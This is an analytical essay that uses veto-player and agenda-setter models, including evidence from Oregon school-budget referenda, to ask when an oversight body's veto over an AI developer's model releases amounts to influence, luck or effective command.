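# When Veto Power Turns into Agenda-Setting and Effective Command

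## Basic concepts of vetoes, proposals and defaults

A veto is a right to stop a decision that somebody else wants to take. A president may hold one over bills, a constitutional court over laws, and a regulator or a company's safety committee over the release of an AI model. Formally, the holder can only refuse, and the rules then determine what happens. Agenda-setting is the separate power to choose which options come up for decision. Political scientists and economists have studied for decades how the two powers interact. Most of their work concerns legislatures, and in most of it the party that writes the proposals has an advantage over the party that can only reject them.

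An oversight body that can stop an AI developer but not tell it what to do could address two fears: that the developer will release an unsafe system, and that too few people will control AI. The body could prevent a disaster without becoming a new centre of command, but only if its power to block doesn't also let it direct the developer. A body that can keep refusing until it sees the proposal it wants may be no weaker than one that writes the proposal itself.

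### The release scale

Let 0 stand for no release of a new model and 1 for unrestricted release. The points between stand for limited release, such as access for a few vetted customers or general access with some functions switched off. The developer is the proposer, the party that decides which option comes up for approval. The oversight body is a vetoer, a party that must consent before a proposal takes effect. Each has an ideal point, the option it likes best, and likes other options less the further they are from it. The developer's ideal point is 1 and the oversight body's is 0.3.

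The default, also called the status quo or the reversion point, is what happens if no proposal wins approval. If nobody may release the model without the oversight body's consent, the default is 0, and the body has to compare every proposal with 0, even though it would prefer 0.3. Since 0 lies 0.3 below the body's ideal point, the body gains from any option less than 0.3 away from that point, which means everything between 0 and 0.6. The developer gains from anything above 0. The winset is the set of options that every party with a veto prefers to the default, here everything between 0 and 0.6. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) gives the general rule for a single line, which is that a party with ideal point *x*<sub>A</sub>, facing a default *x*<sub>0</sub>, prefers everything between *x*<sub>0</sub> and 2*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>.

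How much a veto is worth depends on the default. Suppose a limited version of the model is already on sale, at 0.5, and stays there unless both sides agree on a change. The developer wants to go up and the oversight body wants to go down, so the winset is empty. If instead unrestricted release goes ahead unless both agree on something else, the default is 1. The developer then already has what it wants, and the body cannot change the outcome by refusing proposals.

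The symmetry is a simplification. A real oversight body may fear an accident more than it regrets a delay, and would then reject 0.55 even though 0.55 is closer to its ideal point than 0 is. This would lower the upper end of the winset but would not change the reasoning.

### Veto players and the shrinking winset

The political scientist George Tsebelis extended this kind of analysis to any number of parties. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required for a policy decision. The developer in the example is also a veto player, since nobody can force it to release anything. A new law normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president in the United States, and of the parliament in Greece. Tsebelis argued that the number of veto players and their ideal points explain more about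 a country's capacity for change than the usual labels, such as presidential or parliamentary.

Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, because any option that four parties all prefer to the default is also one that any three of them prefer. Moving veto players further apart along a line can't enlarge it either. Tsebelis calls the result policy stability, meaning that large departures from the default become impossible.

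Put a second vetoer on the release scale, a security agency perhaps, and keep the default at 0.

| Ideal point of the second vetoer | Options it prefers to no release | Winset of all three parties |
|---|---|---|
| (no second vetoer) | – | 0 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0 | none | empty |

The agency at 0.5 changes nothing, because it stands between the oversight body and the developer, so any option that suits both of them also suits the agency. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this absorption. His example is the French president, whose power to refuse to sign government ordinances is a real obstacle only when he doesn't belong to the parliamentary majority. François Mitterrand, a Socialist facing a right-wing majority, refused to sign, and the majority then passed the same measures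 as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Counting vetoers can therefore be badly misleading, since ten agencies at 0.5 would add less constraint than one at 0.2.

The effect of a veto also depends on the default it protects. Suppose unrestricted release is the default, and three agencies must all agree before the government can impose any limit. If their ideal points are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the agency at 0.9 will accept nothing below 0.8, and the two more cautious agencies cannot impose a stricter limit. Extra vetoes make releases harder only where the default is no release. Tsebelis takes no side on whether stability is good, reasoning sensibly that people's views of it will depend on whether they like the status quo.

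Many oversight bodies are committees, and a committee doesn't automatically have an ideal point. When several issues are at stake, majority preferences can cycle, with one option preferred to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. On a single line, with the preferences assumed here, such cycles don't occur, and the middle member's ideal point can represent the committee's. Suppose five members have ideal points at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Under simple majority rule, the committee accepts whatever the member at 0.3 accepts, up to 0.6. If the rules require four votes out of five, the member at 0.2 becomes decisive and the limit drops to 0.4, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Tsebelis shows more generally that the winset shrinks as the majority a collective veto player needs gets larger.

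It is less certain how well the theory fits real politics. Tsebelis tested it on labour laws in European democracies and found that the most ideologically diverse governments passed about one significant law fewer than single-party governments. Ganghof objects that this result loses statistical significance when four unusual governments are excluded. His deeper objection is that the reasoning is circular, because researchers can't observe an actor's ideal point and so infer it from the same behaviour they use it to explain. With enough freedom in assigning preferences, they can fit a veto-player explanation to nearly any outcome. The same problem arises in AI cases, where an oversight body's ideal point is never written down. The arithmetic of the winset still holds, but its results for a real case depend on how accurately the actors' preferences are estimated.

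### Who picks from the winset

A winset usually contains many options, so predicting which one will become policy requires knowing who makes the proposal. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) reserves the term "agenda setter" for the veto player who makes a "take it or leave it" proposal to the others. A proposal outside the winset would fail, because some veto player would reject it and the default would stand. The agenda setter therefore proposes the option it likes best within the winset.

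The developer would therefore propose just under 0.6 on the release scale, which the oversight body barely prefers to no release. If the oversight body made the take-it-or-leave-it proposal instead, it would propose 0.3 and the developer would accept, so the right to propose shifts the outcome by about 0.3.

Agenda control matters less when the winset is small. If the security agency is added at 0.1, the developer could get just under 0.2, the oversight body could get no more than that, and the agency would propose 0.1. The gap between the best and worst choice of proposer falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Tsebelis notes that when no change is possible, it makes no difference who controls the agenda.

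He concludes that Congress has the upper hand in American legislation, even though the system is called presidential, because Congress writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it. A president can dominate public debate about a bill and still have no control over its text. When the Clinton administration sent its health-care draft to Congress, the committees made so many conflicting changes that the project collapsed.

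### Refusing, gatekeeping and proposing

People often use "veto" loosely for any power to prevent something, but these powers have different effects. A vetoer turns down a proposal that somebody has already drafted. A gatekeeper, as political scientists use the term, can keep a matter off the agenda from the start. The gatekeeper decides whether there will be any decision, but may have no say in what the decision is. The proposer chooses which proposal comes up for approval.

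Gatekeeping can be a harsher form of veto than the right to refuse a final choice, even though it sounds milder. Suppose a company's safety committee decides whether the question of a release reaches the board. The committee's ideal point is 0.3, the board's is 0.8, and the default, no release, is 0. If the question reaches the board, the board will choose 0.8, which is further from the committee's ideal point than 0 is. The committee therefore blocks the question, because it can't control what the board would choose afterwards. If the committee could instead refuse the board's final choice but not block the question, the board would settle for something just under 0.6, which both prefer to 0.

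Committees of the US Congress decide whether bills in their field go forward. Shepsle and Weingast (1987) argue in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* that this power alone is purely defensive, because after a committee releases a bill, other members can amend it into something the committee likes less than the existing law. Writing the first draft doesn't solve this problem if others may amend it freely, so the right to propose first is much weaker than the right to make a final offer.

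A veto at the end of the process can shape the outcome without being used. In Shepsle and Weingast's example, a three-member legislature considers a committee's bill, and a member moves an amendment that two of the three prefer to the bill but that the committee likes less than the existing law. Without a final veto, the amendment passes. With one, the mover's supporter expects the committee to kill the amended bill and leave the existing law in place. This member prefers the committee's original bill to the existing law, and so votes the amendment down. Because of this effect, Shepsle and Weingast credit the final veto with "offensive capabilities" that gatekeeping lacks.

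They locate that veto in the conference committees that reconcile House and Senate versions of a bill. In the conferences they counted from 1981 to 1983, fewer than one negotiator in a hundred came from outside the committees that had handled the bill. The congressional case doesn't isolate the effect of a veto, though, because these committees also write the bills. And the threat of a veto doesn't stop an amendment that the committee dislikes but still prefers to the old law. Everybody knows a veto would leave the committee worse off, so the amendment passes.

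### The puzzle of the ruling vetoer

Nearly all of this favours the proposer. *Proposal Rights and Political Power* (Kalandrakis, 2004) proves that in bargaining over a divisible good, whatever the voting rights, any division can be made the expected result by some assignment of the right to propose. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) goes further. It shows that a sole agenda setter who can propose again after each vote, over enough rounds with a fixed end, gets her favourite policy from a majority of far-sighted voters, whatever the initial default. This requires that for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. A veto breaks that condition. For example, once the release scale is anywhere from 0.3 to 1, no further move suits both the developer and the oversight body. A veto is therefore valuable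 protection against a dictatorial proposer, but it falls short of the power to govern. Tsebelis finds the same point in Livy, who described the Roman tribunes as objects of contempt because they could protest by veto while the other party governed.

Vetoers sometimes end up writing the text. France's Constitutional Court could only review laws, but Tsebelis reports that during the years when parliamentary majorities swung between left and right, they began copying the Court's exact wording into their laws so that it would not strike those laws down.

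Ganghof suggests how this could happen. The standard theory assumes that a vetoer accepts even the smallest improvement on the default. An opposition party may refuse small improvements because voters would punish it for helping the government, and a government that knows this has to offer more. Ganghof measures the effect with a ratio, the largest distance from its ideal point that a party will tolerate divided by the distance between that point and the default. At a ratio of 1, the oversight body accepts anything up to 0.6. At a ratio of 0.6, it accepts nothing above 0.48. At a ratio of zero, it accepts only 0.3, and the developer, still the only party with a right to propose, can either propose 0.3 or release nothing. If the body then changed its mind and wanted 0.2, the developer would have to follow, much as policy follows the wishes of a sole ruler.

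To get there, the oversight body would have to convince the developer that it would also reject 0.5 and 0.4, even though either would be better for the oversight body than no release. The developer has little reason to believe this if there is only one proposal and nothing comes after it.

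## What a bare veto secures when there is one proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a single final offer in local government. An official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest budget he can get and proposes one figure to the voters. If they reject it, the district's spending reverts to a level that the law sets in advance. Political scientists call this the setter model, after the "agenda setter" who makes the offer.

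### Deriving the offer

Solving the model starts with the last move, where the oversight body can only compare the offer with the default. Its ideal point is *v* and the default is *s*. When *s* = 0, it accepts any offer up to 2*v*.

The developer moves first and offers the highest point the body will accept. If *v* is 0.5 or less, that point is 2*v*. If *v* is higher, 2*v* lies beyond the end of the scale, so the developer offers 1. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2019) uses this result as its benchmark, with the same default and proposer at 1.

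At *v* = 0.3 the offer is 0.6 rather than slightly less because Romer and Rosenthal assume an indifferent voter votes yes.

The veto is therefore worth having, because it reduces the distance between the release and the body's ideal point from 0.7, where the developer would release at 1, to 0.3. But no release is also 0.3 away, so the body ends up no better off than if the developer had never built the model, and the developer keeps the whole benefit of the release. A body with an ideal point of 0.8 does better, because it gets 1, which it much prefers to 0. Its veto makes no difference to that outcome, though, since the developer would have released at 1 anyway.

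The developer does this well even though it has more to lose from a refusal, which would leave it 1 away from its ideal point, against 0.3 for the body. In most bargaining, the side that needs the deal more gets worse terms. Here the developer's greater need doesn't matter, because it knows that the body will accept.

The outcome also depends heavily on who sits on the oversight body. As long as the body's ideal point, *v*, is below 0.5, every change of 0.1 in *v* moves the release by 0.2. A government that wanted a release of 0.3 could therefore get it by appointing a body that wants 0.15, because the developer would offer that body 0.3, leaving it indifferent between the release and nothing.

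### Moving the default

If the default is some point *s* below *v*, then by the same reasoning the developer offers 2*v* − *s* or 1, whichever is lower. If the default is above *v*, the winset is empty and the developer makes no offer. For the oversight body at 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Default | What the body accepts | What the developer does | Outcome | Distance from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
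| 0 | 0 to 0.6 | offers 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | offers 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | offers 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | only 0.3 | nothing to gain | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | makes no offer | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | makes no offer | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | anything | makes no offer | 1 | 0.7 |

In every row, the outcome is exactly as far from 0.3 as the default is. How well the body does depends entirely on the default, and the veto only ensures that the outcome is no worse for the body than the default.

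The top half of the table shows the result that made the setter model famous. As the default falls from 0.3 to 0, the release rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Romer and Rosenthal prove the same pattern for budgets. As long as the default is below what the middle voter wants, lowering it never reduces the approved budget and usually increases it. They give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, even though the old bridge is about to be torn down and its condition should not affect the size of its replacement. They add that most voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without their approval, because this removes the threat of having no service at all.

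In 1976, members of Congress wanted to make federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could increase spending on programmes that nobody was willing to lose, because agencies could present a zero budget as the alternative. The same could happen with AI releases. If the developer makes one final offer, a law that bans every model until the oversight body approves it leads to a release level of 0.6, while a law that automatically allows limited release at 0.2 leads to 0.4, even though the ban looks tougher.

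Now suppose the oversight body can also decide what happens when no proposal wins approval. It will set the default at 0.3, its ideal point. The developer would like more, but the body would veto any change, so the release is at 0.3 without the body proposing anything. If the body later came to want 0.2, it would move the default and the release would follow. The body has effective command because the outcome is its ideal point and moves when that point moves, even though it has no formal right to propose.

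It is the first route from veto to command because it works with a single proposal and without bluffing. A body with a default of 0.3 would turn down 0.5.

Setting the default is nearly the same in substance as proposing, but the legal forms are different, and people who are careful about who may propose can easily overlook who sets the default. A regulator might let a developer serve vetted customers while an application is pending. A court might issue an interim order, and a company's charter might specify how a model may run until the safety committee has decided. None of these is a proposal that the developer can refuse, yet each sets the default against which everyone compares later proposals. Kartik and colleagues suggest future research on defaults that the vetoer chooses in advance.

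This kind of command is limited because a default of 0.3 only permits a release to a few vetted customers. The developer may not use that permission if the release wouldn't cover its costs. The real default is then 0 again, and the developer can go back to offering 0.6.

Partial control of the default secures only part of what a veto holder wants. An order that takes a model off the market, as a US government order did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, moves the default from release to no release. If the developer then makes one final offer, the outcome on the release scale would fall from 1 to 0.6, not to 0.3. The developer can also use the default to its advantage. If it can put a version on sale at 0.6 before it needs anyone's consent, and the rules let that version stay on sale, it can keep the release at 0.6 by vetoing any tightening.

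### The evidence from Oregon's school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal proposed Oregon as a test. School districts there had to ask voters every year to approve any operating budget above a legal limit. The limit was a base derived from the district's spending in 1916 and raised by 6 percent a year. Some districts had a large base, but many had a small one or none, so their default was close to zero. The superintendent couldn't change the default. If superintendents were making take-it-or-leave-it offers, districts with lower defaults should spend more, whereas the default would make no difference to spending if competition between proposals always led to the budget the middle voter wanted.

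In 1989, 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no tax base and had to hold a vote every year. Education Week (1989) reported that rejections had shut schools in several instances.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the school year 1971–72. They estimated how proposed spending per student varied with family income, the cost to a household of an extra dollar of spending, the number of students per family and the default. They used a second set of equations to relate the proposals to the share of yes votes. They also allowed for a threshold, reasoning that if the default is too low to open the schools, it hardly matters whether it is zero or a little more.

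The estimate of this threshold is about $211 per student, with a standard error of about $39. Districts just below it proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it. The average proposal was $957 per student, so the difference is more than $100 per student. The coefficient behind the 14.3 percent estimate is nearly three times its standard error.

Above the threshold, the results fit the simple formula badly. Under 2*v* − *s*, proposals should fall as the default rises, but Ladha and colleagues found that they rose by almost 2 percent for every 10 percent increase in the default. Their two estimates imply that proposals were back at the level of the districts facing closure once the default reached about $430. Uncertain turnout could explain the rise. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, had already extended the theory to that case, where a higher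 default can either raise or lower proposals. Another possibility is that districts that spent a lot in 1916 had a lasting taste for schooling that family income and tax costs don't capture. Under either explanation, the Oregon data are much stronger evidence that the threat of closure raises spending than they are for the exact formula.

Superintendents also didn't know exactly what voters would accept. If they had, every budget would have passed narrowly on the first vote, but 69 of the 111 passed on the first vote and the rest needed up to four. Districts received an average of $229 per student in state aid, which would have been available even after a failed vote, but the estimates suggest that voters acted as if it didn't exist. This made the default look worse than it was and strengthened the superintendent's position. The proposer's power therefore depends on the default as the vetoer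 sees it. A developer would gain the same advantage by convincing an oversight body that refusing a model would do more harm than it really would.

On 19 May 1987, Oregon's voters changed the default. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*, 55.5 percent of them approved a measure that let school districts keep levying as much for operations as in the year before without a new vote. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) reported that by mid-September, 37 districts had fallen back on this "safety net", as people called it, after failed votes.

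*The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal 2017) used this change as a second test. Before 1987 the default was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. The paper found that this safety net sharply limited superintendents' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This test is better than the first in an important respect, because the change in the default came from a new law rather than from a district's spending in 1916. Other changes in Oregon during those years could still have influenced the result.

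However, a default tied to last year's result has a drawback for the vetoer. Suppose the oversight body accepts 0.6 for one model, and the same terms become the default for the next. The body can now stop the developer from going to 0.7, but it can't get back to 0.3. Inflation gradually eroded the safety net for Oregon's schools, but a rule about AI releases might contain nothing that erodes the default in a similar way.

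Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found the same threat at work in later Oregon budgets. They studied referenda between 1981 and 1986 and concluded that large districts used low defaults, and the closures these implied, to get more than voters wanted. In New York, however, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1992), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, found that only large districts behaved like budget-maximizers, while small ones stayed closer to what the middle voter wanted. Evidently, a proposer who can make a final offer doesn't always use that power fully.

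### Which assumptions hold for AI releases

Rosenthal (1990) admitted in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Some of that structure fits AI releases well, but some hardly fits at all.

The assumption of a single proposer fits best. Voters in Oregon couldn't hold out for the budget they wanted, because nobody else could put it on the ballot. Similarly, only the developer can offer its own model for release. Rival developers don't change this, since the oversight body can approve one company's model without giving up another's. If the body could choose only one, perhaps for a government contract, two developers that both want 1, but would rather win with a lower offer than lose, would keep lowering their offers until one reached 0.3.

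The assumption that the developer knows the oversight body's preferences is much harder to defend. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the body's ideal point is 0.1 and a 40 percent chance that it is 0.3, and wants the highest average release. If it offers 0.6, the body accepts only if its ideal point is 0.3, so the average is 0.24. If it offers 0.2, the body accepts in either case, and the average is 0.2. With a single offer, the developer would therefore choose 0.6, even though it expects a 60 percent chance of refusal.

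The developer can do better by offering a choice between 0.2 and 0.4. The cautious body takes 0.2. The relaxed body is equally far from both and, if ties go to the developer, takes 0.4. The average rises to 0.28, and neither body refuses. The relaxed body also gains. It ends up 0.1 from its ideal point instead of 0.3, because the option of 0.2 is in effect a better default.

Kartik and colleagues show that when the proposer is uncertain about the vetoer's preferences, offering a menu is usually better for the proposer than making a single offer. In some cases, the proposer's best menu is everything from 0 to 1, and the vetoer picks its ideal point. This happens, for instance, when lower ideal points within that range are more likely than higher ones, so that the risk of a refusal is large. When the proposer knows the voters' preferences, however, a second option only lets them avoid the one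 the proposer wants. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) therefore starts from the prediction that Oregon's officials should propose one budget even when the rules allowed two at once.

A vetoer can get its ideal point from a single round without controlling the default, but only because the proposer doesn't know what the vetoer wants. Once the developer learns that the body wants 0.3, it can withdraw the menu and offer 0.6. A developer facing a new oversight body knows little about its preferences, and the body has a reason not to reveal how much it would tolerate.

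The oversight body may also be ignorant, and this doesn't help it. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) analyses a proposer that privately sees which options are available and picks one, and an approver that may be unable to evaluate it. Regulators are one of its intended cases. In the paper's worked example, the proposer has eight options and the approver has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. The proposer proposes something that benefits both sides 84 percent of the time, but an approver that can't evaluate the proposal approves it only about 17 percent of the time. Overall, only 34 percent of proposals pass.

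The approver has good reason to be so suspicious, because if it always said yes, the proposer would more often offer an option that benefits only itself. But both sides do much worse than they would if the proposer could bind itself to options that benefit both. On a scale where the default is worth 0, the approver can expect 0.1 instead of 0.53, and the proposer 0.58 instead of 1.47. An oversight body that can't evaluate advanced models might therefore use its veto constantly and gain very little. Giving it better evaluators can benefit the developer too, because more of the developer's good proposals would pass.

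The developer may also produce the evidence that the body relies on. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) lets the proposer choose a test as well as a proposal. They solve the case in which the vetoer's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal point, so its decision depends on its expected ideal point. They find that when the expected disagreement is large enough, the proposer does best by revealing part of the truth, and can do so with a test that has two possible results.

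On the release scale, for example, an older version stays on sale at 0.3 if the body refuses the new model. The body would want 0.9 for a safe new model and 0.1 for a dangerous one, and believes the model has a 25 percent chance of being safe. On average it wants 0.3, so it accepts nothing higher. With a perfect test, the developer would get unrestricted release in 25 percent of cases. It does better with a laxer test that passes every safe model and about 15 percent of the dangerous ones. After a pass, the model has a 69 percent chance of being safe, which is just enough for the body to accept unrestricted release, at 1. The developer then gets unrestricted release in 36 percent of cases. Although the body understands all of this, it gains nothing from the test, because a pass leaves it indifferent between 1 and the older version. A body with its own testers could choose a stricter test.

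A real release has several terms, including who gets access, which functions stay switched on, how closely the developer monitors use and when the release happens, so a single line can't represent it. With one vetoer and two such terms, the body accepts any combination that is no further from its ideal point than the default is, and these combinations form a disc. Unless the developer's own ideal point lies inside the disc, the developer picks a point on the edge, which still leaves the body exactly as far from its ideal point as the default would have. If the two sides care about different terms, there is more to gain from a deal, but the party that makes the final offer gets the gain.

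A sole agenda setter who can keep making proposals has more power over a committee when no single member has a veto. Her power grows further when side payments or other benefits can go to some members and not others. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves that, in one class of problems with such benefits, three rounds are enough for her to get the outcome she wants if the rules require no more than a two-thirds majority. A developer would therefore find it easier to manage an oversight committee that decides by majority than a single regulator whose agreement is required.

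The assumption that there is only one proposal fails outright. A developer can normally change a model after a refusal and ask again. Oregon's school districts could also ask again, though few superintendents cut their budgets much when they did. Of the 42 districts in the 1971 sample that lost the first vote, 16 came back with the same budget and three with a slightly larger one. Only ten cut it by more than 2 percent. All 42 eventually got a budget through, and Ladha and colleagues suspect that some people who had first voted no changed their minds as the closure of the schools came nearer. A regulator that sees the same developer again with every new model is in a much better position to hold out for a better offer than an electorate, whose thousands of members vote separately and can't easily agree to do so.

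## How to tell command from influence and luck

A regulator that holds out for a better offer and gets one has influenced the release, but it may be far from commanding it. A body that can veto but has no right to propose has effective command only if the release matches its ideal point and would have moved with that point. If the body had wanted 0.2 or 0.4 instead of 0.3, the release would have been at 0.2 or 0.4.

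An observer who knows what the body wants can check from a single release whether the two match. It is harder to establish whether the release would have followed the body's wishes if they had been different. The table shows whether it would have in four arrangements where the developer wants 1 and makes one final offer.

| Arrangement | Release if the body wants 0.2 | If it wants 0.3 | If it wants 0.4 |
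|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Veto, default fixed at 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Veto, default fixed at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Veto, and the body sets the default | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With the default fixed at 0, this is the setter model. If the body's ideal point *v* is above 0 and below 0.5, the release is at 2*v*, which moves with *v* but never equals it, so the body has influence but not command. With the default fixed at 0.3, a body that wants 0.3 gets it, but only because the law happens to match its preference. If it came to want 0.2, the developer would block the change. Only the body that sets its own default has effective command, but the middle column alone doesn't distinguish it from the body with the lucky default.

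Similarly, if the default is 0, a body that wants no release at all can get its ideal point every time by refusing everything. But if it came to want 0.1, the developer would offer 0.2. A body can therefore block every proposal without having command.

Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, measure power in a way that comes close to the second requirement. They divide the change in the outcome by the small change in a player's ideal point that would cause it. The ratio is 1 for a body with command, since the outcome moves by the same amount and in the same direction as its ideal point. It is 0 for a body whose wishes make no difference, and 2 for the body in the setter model as long as it wants less than 0.5. They calculate the ratio for an agenda setter who needs the votes of four out of five voters, with a default of 0 and every ideal point drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.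 The average is 0.625 for the agenda setter, 0.15 for each voter and 0.75 for the five voters together.

On this measure, the voters as a group have slightly more power than the agenda setter. The release example gives an even stranger result. If the developer's ideal point fell from 1 to 0.9, the developer would still offer 0.6, but if the body's fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the offer would drop to 0.4. The body would seem to have all the power, even though the bargain leaves it no better off than no release. The definition of command therefore also needs the match.

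Command can also be limited to part of the scale. If the committee whose members want 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 decides by simple majority and any member may propose, it chooses 0.3, the middle member's ideal point. When that member's ideal point shifts, the committee's choice shifts with it, but only between 0.2 and 0.5, because beyond those points another member becomes the middle one.

### What the voting rules show

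A law or a company charter usually states whose consent a decision needs. The sociologist James Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, used such rules to separate the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, explains how to calculate both, starting with a list of every possible combination of yes and no votes. A member has a "swing" in each combination where the decision passes with that member's yes vote but would fail without it. The member's power to prevent is its number of swings divided by the number of combinations that pass, and its power to initiate is the same number of swings divided by the number that fail.

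If the developer and the oversight body must both agree, their votes can combine in four ways. Only yes-yes passes, and the body can block it by switching to no, so its power to prevent is 1/1. The other three combinations fail, and the body can reverse only one of them by switching its vote, the one where the developer votes yes and the body votes no. Its power to initiate is therefore 1/3. If five parties must all agree, one of the 32 combinations passes and 31 fail, so each party's power to prevent is 1 and its power to initiate is 1/31.

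| Rule | Combinations that pass | Combinations that fail | Swings per member | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two must agree | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All of five must agree | 1 | 31 | 1 | 1 | 1/31 |
| Four of five must agree | 6 | 26 | 4 | 2/3 | 2/13 |
| Three of five must agree | 16 | 16 | 6 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Any one of five is enough | 31 | 1 | 1 | 1/31 | 1 |

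The last row describes two of Coleman's examples, a fire alarm that anybody can set off and a stream that any one of five farmers can pollute. Both are the exact reverse of the unanimity rule. Under simple majority the two measures are equal, so *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) uses them only for the election of the Greek president, which needed 60 percent of the votes.

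Leech stresses that somebody with full power to prevent is not a dictator, who would score 1 on both measures. The United States, for example, can block certain important International Monetary Fund decisions but can't pass them alone.

Coleman's scores help correct the idea that a veto amounts to control, but they don't show whether a particular vetoer has command. Coleman uses "initiating" to mean turning a failure into a success, not writing the proposal. The developer and the oversight body both score 1 for preventing action and 1/3 for initiating it, even though the developer keeps the whole benefit when it makes the final offer. A body that sets the default also scores 1/3 for initiating if both must agree to any change, although it gets the release it wants. Coleman said that an analysis of the rules is a useful input to predictions of behaviour, but not a basis for them.

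### A body that agrees with the developer

Suppose the oversight body wants unrestricted release, just as the developer does. The release is at 1, which matches the body's ideal point. But with a default of 0 and one final offer, the release would still be at 1 if the body's ideal point were anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

The political philosopher Brian Barry called this luck. According to Lukes and Haglund's *Power and Luck* (2005), he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. If a body would get the release it wants 70 percent of the time without acting, and 90 percent of the time if it acts, its luck is 0.7 and its decisiveness is 0.2. For Barry, an actor's power grows with the range of opposition it can overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than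 Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but no more powerful.

Luxembourg was lucky in this sense in the early European Economic Community. Napel and Widgrén point out that the Treaty of Rome gave it too few votes ever to be decisive, yet it did well because Belgium and the Netherlands held very similar views. Any measure of power based on how often a country got its way would have ranked it highly. They also cite a formula showing that, if every member is equally likely to vote yes or no, a member's rate of agreement with the result is one half plus half its probability of casting the decisive vote. A member with no influence therefore agrees with the result 50 percent of the time, and a member who is decisive in a fifth of votes agrees 60 percent of the time.

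The political scientist Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, tests for power by imagining that everybody else wants something different. This doesn't quite identify command. Suppose the law fixes the default at 0.3 and the body wants 0.3. The body passes Dowding's test because it can refuse to move and keep 0.3, whatever the developer wants. Yet if the body came to want 0.2, it could do nothing to get it. Varying the opponent's wishes shows how well a veto protects its holder, but testing for command requires varying the holder's own wishes, which in a real oversight body can change with every appointment.

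Dowding also argues that some groups are "systematically lucky", because the structure of society gives them what they want even if they don't act. Capitalists are his main example. Lukes and Haglund object that chance alone can't plausibly explain a lasting match between a group's interests and outcomes. Owners of capital constrain governments just by running their businesses, since a government's chances of re-election depend on how those businesses do.

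Their objection applies well to oversight bodies. If a safety committee agrees with the developer year after year, and the developer appointed its members and supplies their information, the agreement is better evidence of the developer's power than of the committee's luck. But appointing the members doesn't guarantee their agreement. Ganghof describes how German parties and constitutional judges agreed that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. The parties also had to consider budgets and elections, so they kept making exceptions, and the court became a crucial vetoer in tax policy. A committee that shares a developer's general aims could similarly disagree with it about a particular release.

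### A body that approves whatever it sees

An oversight body may have strong views about releases and still approve everything, because it can't judge what it is approving. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a superior can overrule a subordinate's choice of project, and either may or may not learn what the projects are worth. If the superior knows, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blindly could be much worse and his favourite is, on average, better for her than no project.

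A subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and his superior isn't. If a developer always understands its model and the oversight body understands it a quarter of the time, the developer has real authority in 75 percent of cases.

In the cherry-picking model of Ali, Mihm and Siga, the uninformed approver refused most proposals. Whether an uninformed approver accepts or refuses depends on how far its interests overlap with the proposer's. It says yes when the proposer's favourite usually benefits it too, but saying no is safer when the favourite often doesn't. Neither response amounts to command, because a body that can't tell a release at 0.4 from one at 0.9 will react to the same documents in the same way whether it wants 0.3 or 0.35.

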